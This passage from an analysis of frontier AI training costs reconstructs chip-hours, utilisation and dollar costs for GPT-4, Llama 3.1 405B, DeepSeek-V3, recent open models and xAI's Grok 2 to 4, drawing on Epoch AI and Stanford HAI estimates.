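| Amortised cost | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Amortised cost, without TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Rental cost | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Acquisition cost | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 |

At 2.4 times a year, costs double about every nine months. Compounded over seven years, growth at the low end of the interval (2.0 times a year) multiplies costs by 128, and growth at the high end (2.9 times a year) multiplies them by more than 1,700.

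The result hardly changed when the researchers took the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, or when they varied the depreciation rate and the assumed dates of purchase and training. An earlier version of the study, with 45 models, also found growth of 2.4 times a year in amortised cost and 2.6 times in rental cost, according to Cottier and colleagues. The trend was flatter when the researchers kept only models within a certain distance of the long-run trend in computation, but they rejected this method because it left out many of the earlier models.

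The treatment of TPUs matters more than any of these choices. Nineteen of the 41 models ran on them, and excluding those models raises the growth rate to about 3 times a year (the text has 2.9 and the results table 3.0). The trend line also fits better, explaining 77% of the variation in the logarithm of cost instead of 58%. Some of the extra scatter must come from errors in the estimated TPU prices. But Google probably did train more cheaply than companies that bought from Nvidia, and if so, leaving out its models overstates how fast costs grew across the industry. The growth rate of 2.4 is better for the frontier as a whole, and the rate of 3 for developers that depend on Nvidia. The study's often-quoted projection of a $1 billion run by the start of 2027 starts from GPT-4's $40 million and applies the 2.4 rate.

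### Where the money goes

On average, chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

The first three shares reveal little about individual models, because they follow almost entirely from fixed mark-ups of 1.64 for servers and 1.23 for networking. Applying those factors to the 91% of the cost that isn't energy gives 45% for chips, 29% for servers and 17% for networking for any model. The networking factor comes from a single reference design for an H100 cluster. The energy share is more specific to each model because it depends on the chip, the year's electricity price and the efficiency of the developer's data centres. Even if that share were wrong by half, energy would remain a small part of the total cost. Obtaining enough power is a separate problem, since Gemini Ultra's cluster needed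 an estimated 35 megawatts.

The shares in the study's abstract are lower because they are based on the cost of developing a model, which also includes staff. They are 15–22% for server components, 9–13% for networking and 2–6% for energy.

### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated development costs for GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Their factor of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and failed attempts brings GPT-4's hardware cost to the $90 million given above.

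They then added staff pay. By combining salary data for Google software engineers with a survey of AI researchers' pay, they estimated a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000 a year per person. Most of that range comes from equity, which they put at $35,000 to $490,000. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they guessed that each listed contributor spent between 5% and 80% of their working time on the model.

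With equity included, staff made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. If hardware was 47–64% of the total for GPT-4, the whole project cost between $140 million and $190 million, or three and a half to nearly five times the amortised cost of the final run. Most of the difference depends on the factor for experiments and the guess about working time.

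The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million, because the number of listed contributors also grew, from 25 to 284. Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting the share forward from so few cases.

"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates that staff account for 49% of Gemini Ultra's development cost, the highest share of any model it covers, and considers that share unusually high. Gemini Ultra's list of 941 contributors is more than three times as long as GPT-4's. The paper adjusts for this by assigning a different workload to each role, down to about 1% of a full-time job for each of the 428 people listed only as "Contributors", but the staff total may still be too high. The low assumed cost of Google's TPUs also raises the staff share. If a TPU cost Google twice as much as the paper assumes,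 the share would fall to about a third.

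## 2024: Llama 3.1 405B and estimates from published GPU-hours

The cost estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra rely on chip-hours that were leaked or calculated from an assumed utilisation. In July 2024, Meta published the actual chip-hours for a model of similar size, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Meta released it with a technical report and a model card, a data sheet that lists the run's GPU-hours, or chip-hours on graphics processing units.

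Published chip-hours let an outsider estimate a training run's cost without assuming a utilisation. If the developer also discloses the model's parameters and training tokens, the outsider can calculate the utilisation as a check. A result far outside the usual 30–50% suggests that one of the figures is wrong or that the hours include other work. The cost of an hour and what the developer counted as part of the run remain uncertain.

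### From Meta's figures to a utilisation

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the pre-training computation as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token, so the usual shortcut applies directly:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 1.8 times the estimate for GPT-4 and about three-quarters of the estimate for Gemini Ultra. The run was therefore close to the largest of its time, though probably not the largest.

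The chip-hours come from the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model despite its title. The 405B model took 30.84 million hours on H100s. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the utilisation was:

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 35%

Meta reports higher utilization in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a late stage that trained the model on very long passages. At 41%, the run would have needed only 26 million chip-hours, which leaves almost 5 million of the reported hours unexplained.

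Most of the gap is probably downtime. Meta's percentages describe how fast the chips worked while training was running, but the chip-hours presumably include the time when it was stopped. Training was interrupted 466 times during one 54-day period, an average of more than eight times a day. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions for maintenance. Of the other 419, about 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failure can force the whole job to restart. Meta still kept training running for more than 90% of the elapsed time. At 90%, a rate of 41% during training would average 37% over the whole period.

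The rest may come from the shortcut, which leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the step that compares each token with the others in the same passage. In a benchmarking guide for the same model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for an 8,192-token training passage. The shortcut gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶, or 8% less. On Nvidia's count, the whole run took about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the utilisation was 38%. At the 400 trillion FLOP per second that each chip achieved in the main stage, this work would take 93% of the published GPU-hours, which fits Meta's "higher than 90%" if Meta counted attention in the same way as Nvidia.

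The reported length of the run is also consistent with 30.84 million chip-hours. That total would have taken 78 days if all 16,384 chips had worked throughout, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives about 90 days. Using only 8,192 chips for roughly the first three weeks would explain the difference.

Checks like these can also reveal mistakes in secondary reports. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the 405B model had taken 39.3 million GPU-hours, which is the total for all three Llama 3.1 models. That figure would imply a utilisation of 27%, well below anything Meta described. The site also gave the training data as 16.55 trillion tokens, a number Meta's researchers had predicted from small experiments before they settled on the final design.

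### The same hours at different prices

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own cluster, so it wasn't billed for the 30.84 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the going rate that Epoch AI uses for an H100, they would have cost $62 million. Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 an hour gives $46 million to $93 million.

Stanford HAI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million, based on cloud rental prices and adjusted for inflation. Dividing that by the published GPU-hours gives about $5.50 an hour. If Stanford HAI's researchers instead calculated the hours by multiplying 90 days by 16,384 chips, they would have used 35.4 million GPU-hours, which implies a price of $4.80 an hour. Both rates are more than twice Epoch AI's.

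Cottier and colleagues give no amortised cost for Llama 3.1 405B because their study ends with models released in 2023, but their formula works for any model. Its first input is the hardware price. Stanford HAI lists the H100 at 22 billion FLOP per second per dollar, which implies a price of $45,000. That probably includes a share of the server, since the same calculation for the A100 gives $24,000, close to the price of an A100 with its server in Cottier and colleagues' data. Adding 23% for networking brings the H100 to about $55,000.

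If training began a year and a half after the first H100s reached buyers, the formula gives a value of $34,000 per chip at the start of training. The run used 3,520 chip-years, so the hardware cost is 3,520 × $34,000 × 0.32, or about $39 million. Stanford HAI estimates that the run drew 25.3 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $4 million, for a total of about $43 million.

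The start value is the weakest part of this calculation because the formula depreciates a chip from the date its type first went on sale, even if the developer bought it much later. If Meta's chips were new and cost the full $55,000 each, the total would be $67 million.

| Basis for the price | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 30.84 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost, chips valued at $34,000 | $1.40 | $43 million |
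| Epoch AI's going rental rate | $2.00 | $62 million |
| Amortised cost, new chips | $2.20 | $67 million |
| Top of Epoch AI's rental range | $3.00 | $93 million |
| Stanford HAI's rental estimate | $5.50 | $170 million |

The highest rental estimate is almost three times the estimate at $2 per GPU-hour, and four times the lower amortised cost. Errors in the number of GPU-hours matter much less, since even Notebookcheck's mistake of counting all three models would raise a cost estimate by only 27%.

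Stanford HAI's cost estimate looks too high for a company of Meta's size. The same index estimates that Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest model of 2023, cost $3 million. Llama 3.1 405B used almost 50 times as much computation and, by these estimates, cost 57 times as much. So a dollar would have bought slightly less computation on the H100 than on the A100s that trained Llama 2, or about the same amount, since the $3 million is rounded. Yet Stanford HAI calculates that the H100 offers 1.7 times the A100's price-performance.

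Cloud prices advertised later also point to a lower figure. A banner on *Llama 3.1* (2024), an introduction to the model by the cloud company Hyperstack, offered H100s at $2.40 an hour on demand and from $1.90 if reserved. However, Hyperstack updated the page in 2025, and rents were probably higher when Meta trained the model in the first half of 2024. An owner charging $2 an hour would not have covered a new chip's depreciation and electricity, which also suggests higher rents. A price between $2 and $3 an hour seems most reasonable for a large customer at the time, which puts the run at $62–93 million.

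Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, said Meta had "spent" the $170 million, although Meta used its own chips rather than renting them.

Whether the cost of large runs rose between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B also depends on the price assumed per GPU-hour. In Stanford HAI's estimates, it more than doubled, from $79 million to $170 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B cost $62 million, less than Stanford HAI's figure for GPT-4, even though it used 1.8 times as much computation. But the comparison is fair only if both prices come from the same kind of contract, and a large customer would also have paid less for GPT-4's A100s than Stanford HAI assumed. The leaked estimate for GPT-4 assumed $1 per GPU-hour and came to $63 million, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B at $2.

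### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million figure

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that scored about as well as the leading closed models on many tests. Its developers did what Meta had not done and multiplied their chip-hours by a price. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost down as follows, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

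| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens accounts for exactly the pre-training total. This would take 54 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek-V3 is built from many small expert networks, as GPT-4 reportedly is, and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The shortcut therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so utilisation in pre-training was about 35% of the 16-bit peak, the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which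 the peak is twice as high, and utilisation was 17% of that peak.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) instead applies general formulas for training cost to DeepSeek-V3's published size. They predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of what DeepSeek reported. But the predicted cost is only $2.9 million, because the formulas use a price of around $1.16 per GPU-hour. Here too, nearly all the difference in cost comes from the hourly price.

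DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed little computation. It took an eleventh of Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours and roughly a twelfth of its FLOP. The two models trained on nearly the same number of tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 used an eleventh as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to keep their chips busy despite the H800's slower links, and 8-bit arithmetic helped. As a result, each chip-hour did about as much training as one of Meta's.

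#### How readers mistook it for a development cost

The report states that the $5.576 million covers only the model's official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Ablation experiments are trial runs in which researchers remove or change one component to see whether it helps. The figure also excludes the cost of DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model on which DeepSeek had tested two of the main design ideas.

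Wide public attention came only in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI. Many people then took the figure for V3's final run as the cost of building R1 or of catching up with American companies. But R1 required further training on top of V3, and V3 had learned from an R1 model during post-training, so neither model's final run covers everything that went into it.

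Even careful publications compared DeepSeek-V3's reported cost with costs of a different kind. Stanford HAI's 2025 index compares DeepSeek-V3's "about $6 million" with Sam Altman's statement that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, a ratio of about 18. Altman was probably talking about the whole project. If both figures cover only the rental cost of the final run, the ratio is between 11 and 14, depending on whether GPT-4's run cost $63 million or $79 million. Stanford HAI's $170 million figure for Llama 3.1 405B is about 30 times DeepSeek's $5.576 million, but a factor of 2.8 comes from the different hourly GPU prices used.

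Stanford HAI notes in a footnote that some reports dispute the figure because salaries, research and capital spending made the true development cost much higher. It links to a January 2025 CNBC article about a report that DeepSeek's hardware spending could be as high as $500 million. That doesn't contradict the $5.576 million, because the $500 million would be the cost of buying all the company's hardware. At the $55,000 per H100 calculated above, even the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $110 million to buy.

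With Cottier and colleagues' factor for experiments and failed attempts, the estimated computing cost of developing V3, excluding salaries, is $7–22 million, with a middle value of $12 million. The factor comes from older models at Western companies and may be too low for a team that tried as many new techniques as DeepSeek did.

None of this affects the comparison with Cotra's forecast, which concerns the most expensive run in the world. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated computation, two years later and on better chips. Even at $5.50 per chip-hour, it would have cost only $15 million. It is useful as a test of the method because it shows how accurately an outsider can reconstruct a run's chip-hours and how easily a correct figure for the final run can mislead readers.

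### Open models from 2025 and 2026

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering training their own models, collects disclosures from many developers, three of which allow the same kind of calculation. It lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. For Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland, it lists about 6 million hours on the H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, it lists about 258,000 H800-hours for reinforcement learning alone. The table below adds the two smaller Llama 3.1 models from Meta's model card and prices every GPU-hour at $2.

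| Model | FLOP by the shortcut | Chip-hours | Implied utilisation (16-bit peak) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 35% | $62 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 25% | $14 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 14% | $2.9 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.79 million | 35% (pre-training) | $5.6 million |
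| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | 29% | $12 million |
| gpt-oss (120B) | tokens not listed | 2.1 million | unknown | $4.2 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | not comparable | 0.26 million | unknown | $0.5 million |

Among the models with at least 70 billion parameters, utilisation over the whole run was between 25% and 35%. Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% is slightly high for these runs, and so is the 40% that estimators often assume when a developer discloses nothing. Assuming 40% for Llama 3.1 405B would have made the estimated chip-hours 13% too low. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same assumption would have given about a third of the true number. It may be harder to keep so many chips busy with a small model, or Meta may have counted other work, such as post-training, that takes up a larger share of a small run.

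Developers tend to publish how fast their chips run while training is going well. Meta's figure for Llama 4 in 2025, for example, was 39% of the 16-bit peak on 32,000 H100s, almost the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. An estimate of chip-hours for the whole run should use a figure at least a tenth lower to allow for stoppages.

The entry for gpt-oss can't be checked in this way, because the table has no token count for it. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, so at 35% utilisation, 2.1 million GPU-hours would be enough for almost 90 trillion training tokens, a strangely high figure that is around six times the number used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI may have spent many of the hours on reinforcement learning, during which chips work far less efficiently, or utilisation may have been low throughout. The explanation affects any estimate of the run's FLOP, but not its cost at $2 an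 hour.

Other disclosures are too incomplete for a cost estimate. The table lists 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, but no training duration or token count. A one-month run on that cluster would have cost $2.9 million, and a three-month run $8.7 million.

All of these later runs are small compared with Llama 3.1 405B. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameters, training data or training time of several of their most computation-intensive models. Estimators of those models' costs must again rely on leaks, photographs of data centres, test scores and company accounts.

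### Costs outside the published hours

Published chip-hours give a minimum for a model's development cost, and the gap between that minimum and the true cost varies widely from model to model.

The first omission is experiments. Meta trained many small models, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each, to choose the design of Llama 3.1 405B. Even a hundred of them at the largest size would add less than 3% to the main run's computation. But Meta also ran experiments on the mix of training data, trained larger models on candidate mixes, and built image, video and speech versions that it had not released. The hours for the 405B model don't appear to cover any of this. At $2 per GPU-hour, Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4 would put the computing cost of the whole project at $74–247 million.

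Failed runs are harder to assess. Meta's researchers wrote that they saw few sudden jumps in the model's error during training and never had to intervene to rescue it. DeepSeek reported that it had no unrecoverable jumps and never had to return to an earlier saved copy. So neither company lost much work within its final run. Their figures don't show whether an earlier attempt failed, and a company that abandons a large run has little reason to publish its hours.

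Chip-hours can also leave out time when chips are reserved but idle. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a paper about a small biology project, reports 2,020 GPU-hours, which covers the time its jobs ran but not the rest of the time the machines were held. The total also excludes some early jobs that had no central log, which the paper estimates would have added about 6%. A developer that counts only the hours used will report a lower cost than one that counts every hour of a reserved cluster, and large developers seldom say which method they used. For Llama 3.1 405B, the gap between the implied and stated utilisation suggests that Meta's hours include stoppages.

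Reinforcement learning adds more to the cost of recent models. Llama 3.1 405B used hardly any, because Meta chose a simpler method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training took 5,000 chip-hours. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning alone used 512 chips for three weeks, or about 50 times as many chip-hours. Applying DeepSeek-V3's cost breakdown to a reasoning model would therefore miss a substantial cost.

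A low published cost may cover only the reinforcement learning, and so understate the cost of the whole model. MiniMax-M1's published cost of $0.53 million covers only this stage. Before it, MiniMax trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion parameters in use per token, this took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost $3.3 million, six times the published figure. Neither figure includes the cost of training the existing model.

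Synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by models, also takes chip time to produce. Meta used more than 25 million synthetic examples to fine-tune the Llama 3.1 models. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter. If the 405B model generated all the examples, with 310 tokens per answer (the average in Meta's fine-tuning data) and 30 answers generated for every one kept, this would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of pre-training compute. Even if the chips were ten times less efficient at generating text than at training, this would add only about 5% to the chip-hours. The share would be much higher for a model that learns from long chains of reasoning, or for a small model that learns from a large one.

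When a larger model acts as a teacher for a smaller one, the teacher's cost rarely appears in the smaller model's total. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an R1 model, but its cost table has no entry for training that teacher. Meta used the 405B model to improve the 8B and 70B versions, whose published hours cover only their own training. Adding a share of the teacher's cost would make each smaller model look far more expensive, but omitting it understates what the model would cost to make from scratch.

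Adapting an existing model can cost far less than training the original. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, a version of Llama 3.1 70B adapted to South-East Asian languages, took about 76,000 chip-hours according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 70B took 7 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the adaptation cost about $150,000 and the original training about $14 million.

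## Late 2024 to 2025: the Grok runs, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The companies that trained the largest models after Llama 3.1 405B did not publish comparable chip-hour figures. Cost estimates for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rely mostly on remarks made at product launches, and those for OpenAI rely partly on satellite images of a data centre. These estimates put the largest known runs of this period at roughly $400–500 million each, six to eight times the cost of Llama 3.1 405B at $2 per chip-hour.

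### From Grok 2 to Grok 3

xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024. Stanford HAI estimated that it cost $107 million to train, as Tom's Hardware reported, and Epoch AI estimates the run at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The chip-hours can be worked out from the launch of the next model. According to The American Bazaar, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis provided 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, ten times as many as Grok 2 had used.

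That leaves 20 million hours for Grok 2. On H100s, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 million hours is a utilisation of 42%, so the two figures are compatible. Stanford HAI's estimate then works out to $5.35 an hour, almost the same high price as in its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 an hour, Grok 2 would have cost about $40 million.

Grok 3 followed in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in Epoch's dataset with an estimated training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The run probably did pass that threshold if the figure of 200 million GPU-hours is right, because the chips would have needed only 14% utilisation. That many hours was also feasible, since xAI had launched its Colossus cluster in September 2024 and the cluster's 100,000 H100s could run 200 million GPU-hours in 83 days.

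The exact size is less certain. Epoch AI gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 65% utilisation at the 16-bit peak, far above the 35% that Meta achieved over its whole run. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI's researchers gave a range of 10 to 15 times Grok 2's computation. Epoch AI's figure is at the top of that range, while the bottom, 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would require a more believable 42% utilisation. xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), says only "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", without naming the models.

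This uncertainty doesn't affect the dollar cost, because xAI's GPU-hours already include any inefficiency. At $2 an hour, 200 million GPU-hours cost $400 million, and Epoch AI's usual range of $1.50 to $3 gives $300–600 million. At the price behind Stanford HAI's Grok 2 estimate, Grok 3 would have cost more than $1 billion.

### The $490 million estimate for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI describes it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has also published a detailed estimate of its cost, electricity use and emissions, all of which start from 246 million H100-hours. The researchers took what was known about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up.

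For electricity, they started with an H100's maximum power of 700 watts. They multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment in the cluster and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and assumed that average power during training is three-quarters of the maximum:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 315 GWh

Epoch AI rounds this to 310 GWh. It then estimates the cost by two methods.

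The median cost is $490 million at a rental price with a 90% interval of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. For the amortised cost, Epoch AI based depreciation on the pace of hardware improvement and added electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The median amortised cost is also $490 million, well below the $1.24 billion projected for 2025.

This agreement is unusual, because Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. The estimates probably agree here partly because the chips were new. At a mid-range price of 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $39 million, which leaves $450 million for hardware. Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate gives the same $450 million if each chip, with its server and networking, was worth about $50,000 when training began, which is close to the price of new equipment. Their full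 formula would treat the chips as about two years old, because H100s had been on sale for that long, and the total would fall to roughly $300 million. Treating the chips as new is more accurate, since xAI built Colossus in 2024.

The other part is the rental price. Renting an H100, at around $2 an hour, had become about as cheap as owning a new one. The match is therefore good evidence that the hourly price is reasonable. It isn't evidence that the number of hours is right, because both methods use the same 246 million hours.

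The range of $467 million to $541 million for Grok 4 is too narrow because it reflects only prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3 for GPT-4.5, and at those prices Grok 4 would cost $370 million to $740 million. Epoch AI also warns that xAI's statements are "often vague" and that its own estimates of FLOP and chip-hours are significantly uncertain.

#### Two estimates of the emissions

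Stanford HAI estimates the run's emissions at 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000 tonnes.

Stanford HAI's figure matches 246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 0.423 kilograms per kilowatt-hour almost exactly. Its 59,200 tonnes for Grok 3 fits the same formula with 200 million hours. Stanford HAI therefore appears to use the same chip-hours as Epoch AI but to count only the chips' own power, leaving out servers, networking and cooling. That accounts for a factor of 1.83 in the difference between the two estimates. Another factor of 1.16 comes from Epoch AI's assumption of 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which it uses because Colossus ran mainly on gas turbines.

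Epoch AI's accounting is more complete, but the difference hardly affects the cost. If the run had used only the chips' 172 GWh, the electricity bill would have been about $18 million lower, less than 4% of the run's total cost. The two emissions figures seem to use the same chip-hours, so Stanford HAI's figure isn't an independent check on the chip-hours.

#### The FLOP and the hours don't fit together well

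The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the 246 million hours are hard to reconcile:

5 × 10²⁶ / (246 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 57%

Epoch AI doesn't state a utilisation rate in its explanation of the cost estimate, and 57% is above the 30–50% it considers typical. Utilisation should be below that range for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

One possible explanation is that xAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so utilisation would be an ordinary 29%. Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so an 8-bit run would reach a high FLOP total without unusual efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit, but xAI hasn't said whether it did the same.

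Otherwise at least one of the figures is wrong. If the hours are right and utilisation was 35%, the run took about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the cost estimate stands. If the FLOP total is right, the run took 400 million hours at the same utilisation, and the cost estimate rises to $800 million at $2 an hour.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls it dubious that Grok 4 took 10²⁷ FLOP, as some people have suggested. With 16-bit numbers, 246 million H100-hours could not reach that total even at 100% utilisation.

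### How reinforcement learning changes the cost

For Grok 4, xAI used reinforcement learning on a scale that earlier developers had used only for pre-training. This makes training costs harder to estimate from FLOP.

During pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can fetch a set of parameters from memory and use them on thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its own attempts at each problem, one token at a time. The chip must fetch the parameters again for every new token, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Developers recover some of the lost speed by generating many attempts in parallel, but some attempts finish long before others, and some have to wait for a program to run or a web page to load. The system then adjusts the parameters at roughly the usual efficiency.

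Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. The gap between those two ranges is a fair indication of how little outsiders know. On an H100 rented at $2 an hour, the price of the same amount of computation varies as follows:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 8 million | $16 million |
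| 20% | 14 million | $28 million |
| 10% | 28 million | $56 million |
| 5% | 56 million | $112 million |
| 1% | 281 million | $560 million |

Suppose a developer spends 100 million chip-hours on pre-training at 35% utilisation and another 100 million on reinforcement learning at 10%. The run costs $400 million, and each stage accounts for half. But reinforcement learning contributes only 3.6 × 10²⁵ of the 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 22%. An outsider who knew the FLOP total and assumed 35% utilisation throughout would estimate the cost at $257 million, more than a third too low. An outsider who made the same assumption but knew the chip-hours instead would get the cost right and overestimate the FLOP by 55%.

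The same problem affects small amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1, took between 1% and 30% of the computation of the underlying model. At 30%, with the utilisation figures from the example, the extra training would cost slightly more than the original pre-training.

Reinforcement learning also removes one way to estimate FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't infer reasoning models' training computation from their test scores, because these models score higher partly by using more computation when they answer. Its list therefore includes o1 and o3 as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no number for either.

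### How many hours did Grok 4 take?

xAI's announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), states that the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster that had grown to 200,000 GPUs. It also mentions a sixfold improvement in the efficiency of training and "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". The journalist Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the comparison more specifically, as ten times the computation that xAI had spent on reinforcement learning for Grok 3. And Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World.

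These statements lead to very different costs. The table below prices each reading at $2 an hour.

| Assumption | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 246 million | $490 million |
| 100 times Grok 2's hours, divided by the sixfold efficiency gain | 330 million | $670 million |
| Grok 3's 200 million hours, plus the same again for reinforcement learning | 400 million | $800 million |
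| Grok 3's hours, plus all 200,000 chips working from one launch to the next | 880 million | $1.8 billion |
| 100 times Grok 2's hours | 2 billion | $4 billion |

Musk's figure can't refer to chip-hours, because two billion hours would have occupied all 200,000 chips for about fourteen months, and Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. He may have counted the efficiency gain as extra computation, which is the assumption in the second row, or he may have multiplied two rough factors of ten.

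"Pretraining scale" is more plausible, but it could mean equal chip-hours or equal FLOP. If Grok 3's pre-training ran at 35% utilisation, matching its FLOP at 10% would take 700 million chip-hours, about as many as the whole cluster could have supplied between the two launches. Matching its chip-hours would have taken less than a third of the cluster's time, so equal chip-hours is the more natural reading.

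Epoch AI's estimate adds only 46 million hours to Grok 3's total. That fits a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning if Grok 3 used about 5 million hours for it, but reinforcement learning would then have taken only about a quarter as many hours as pre-training. xAI would have needed far more hours than Epoch AI estimates to bring reinforcement learning to the scale of pre-training.

There is also some reason to think that Grok 4 can't have cost much less than the estimate. xAI describes pre-training as the advance in Grok 3 and reinforcement learning as the advance in Grok 4, which suggests that both came from the same pre-trained model or similar ones. In that case, Grok 3's 200 million hours are close to a minimum for Grok 4. That minimum depends on a round number from xAI, though, and companies have an incentive to make their runs sound large. On balance, $490 million seems more likely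 to be too low than too high, and $800 million is possible.

If the two models share a pre-training run, adding their costs would count that run twice. The $490 million would cover both models' training except for Grok 3's own post-training. Grok 4 would add about $90 million using Epoch AI's hours, or $400 million if reinforcement learning matched pre-training.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, ten days after xAI launched Grok 3. It was probably trained first, since Epoch AI thinks that the run began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost directly from the hardware:

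| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

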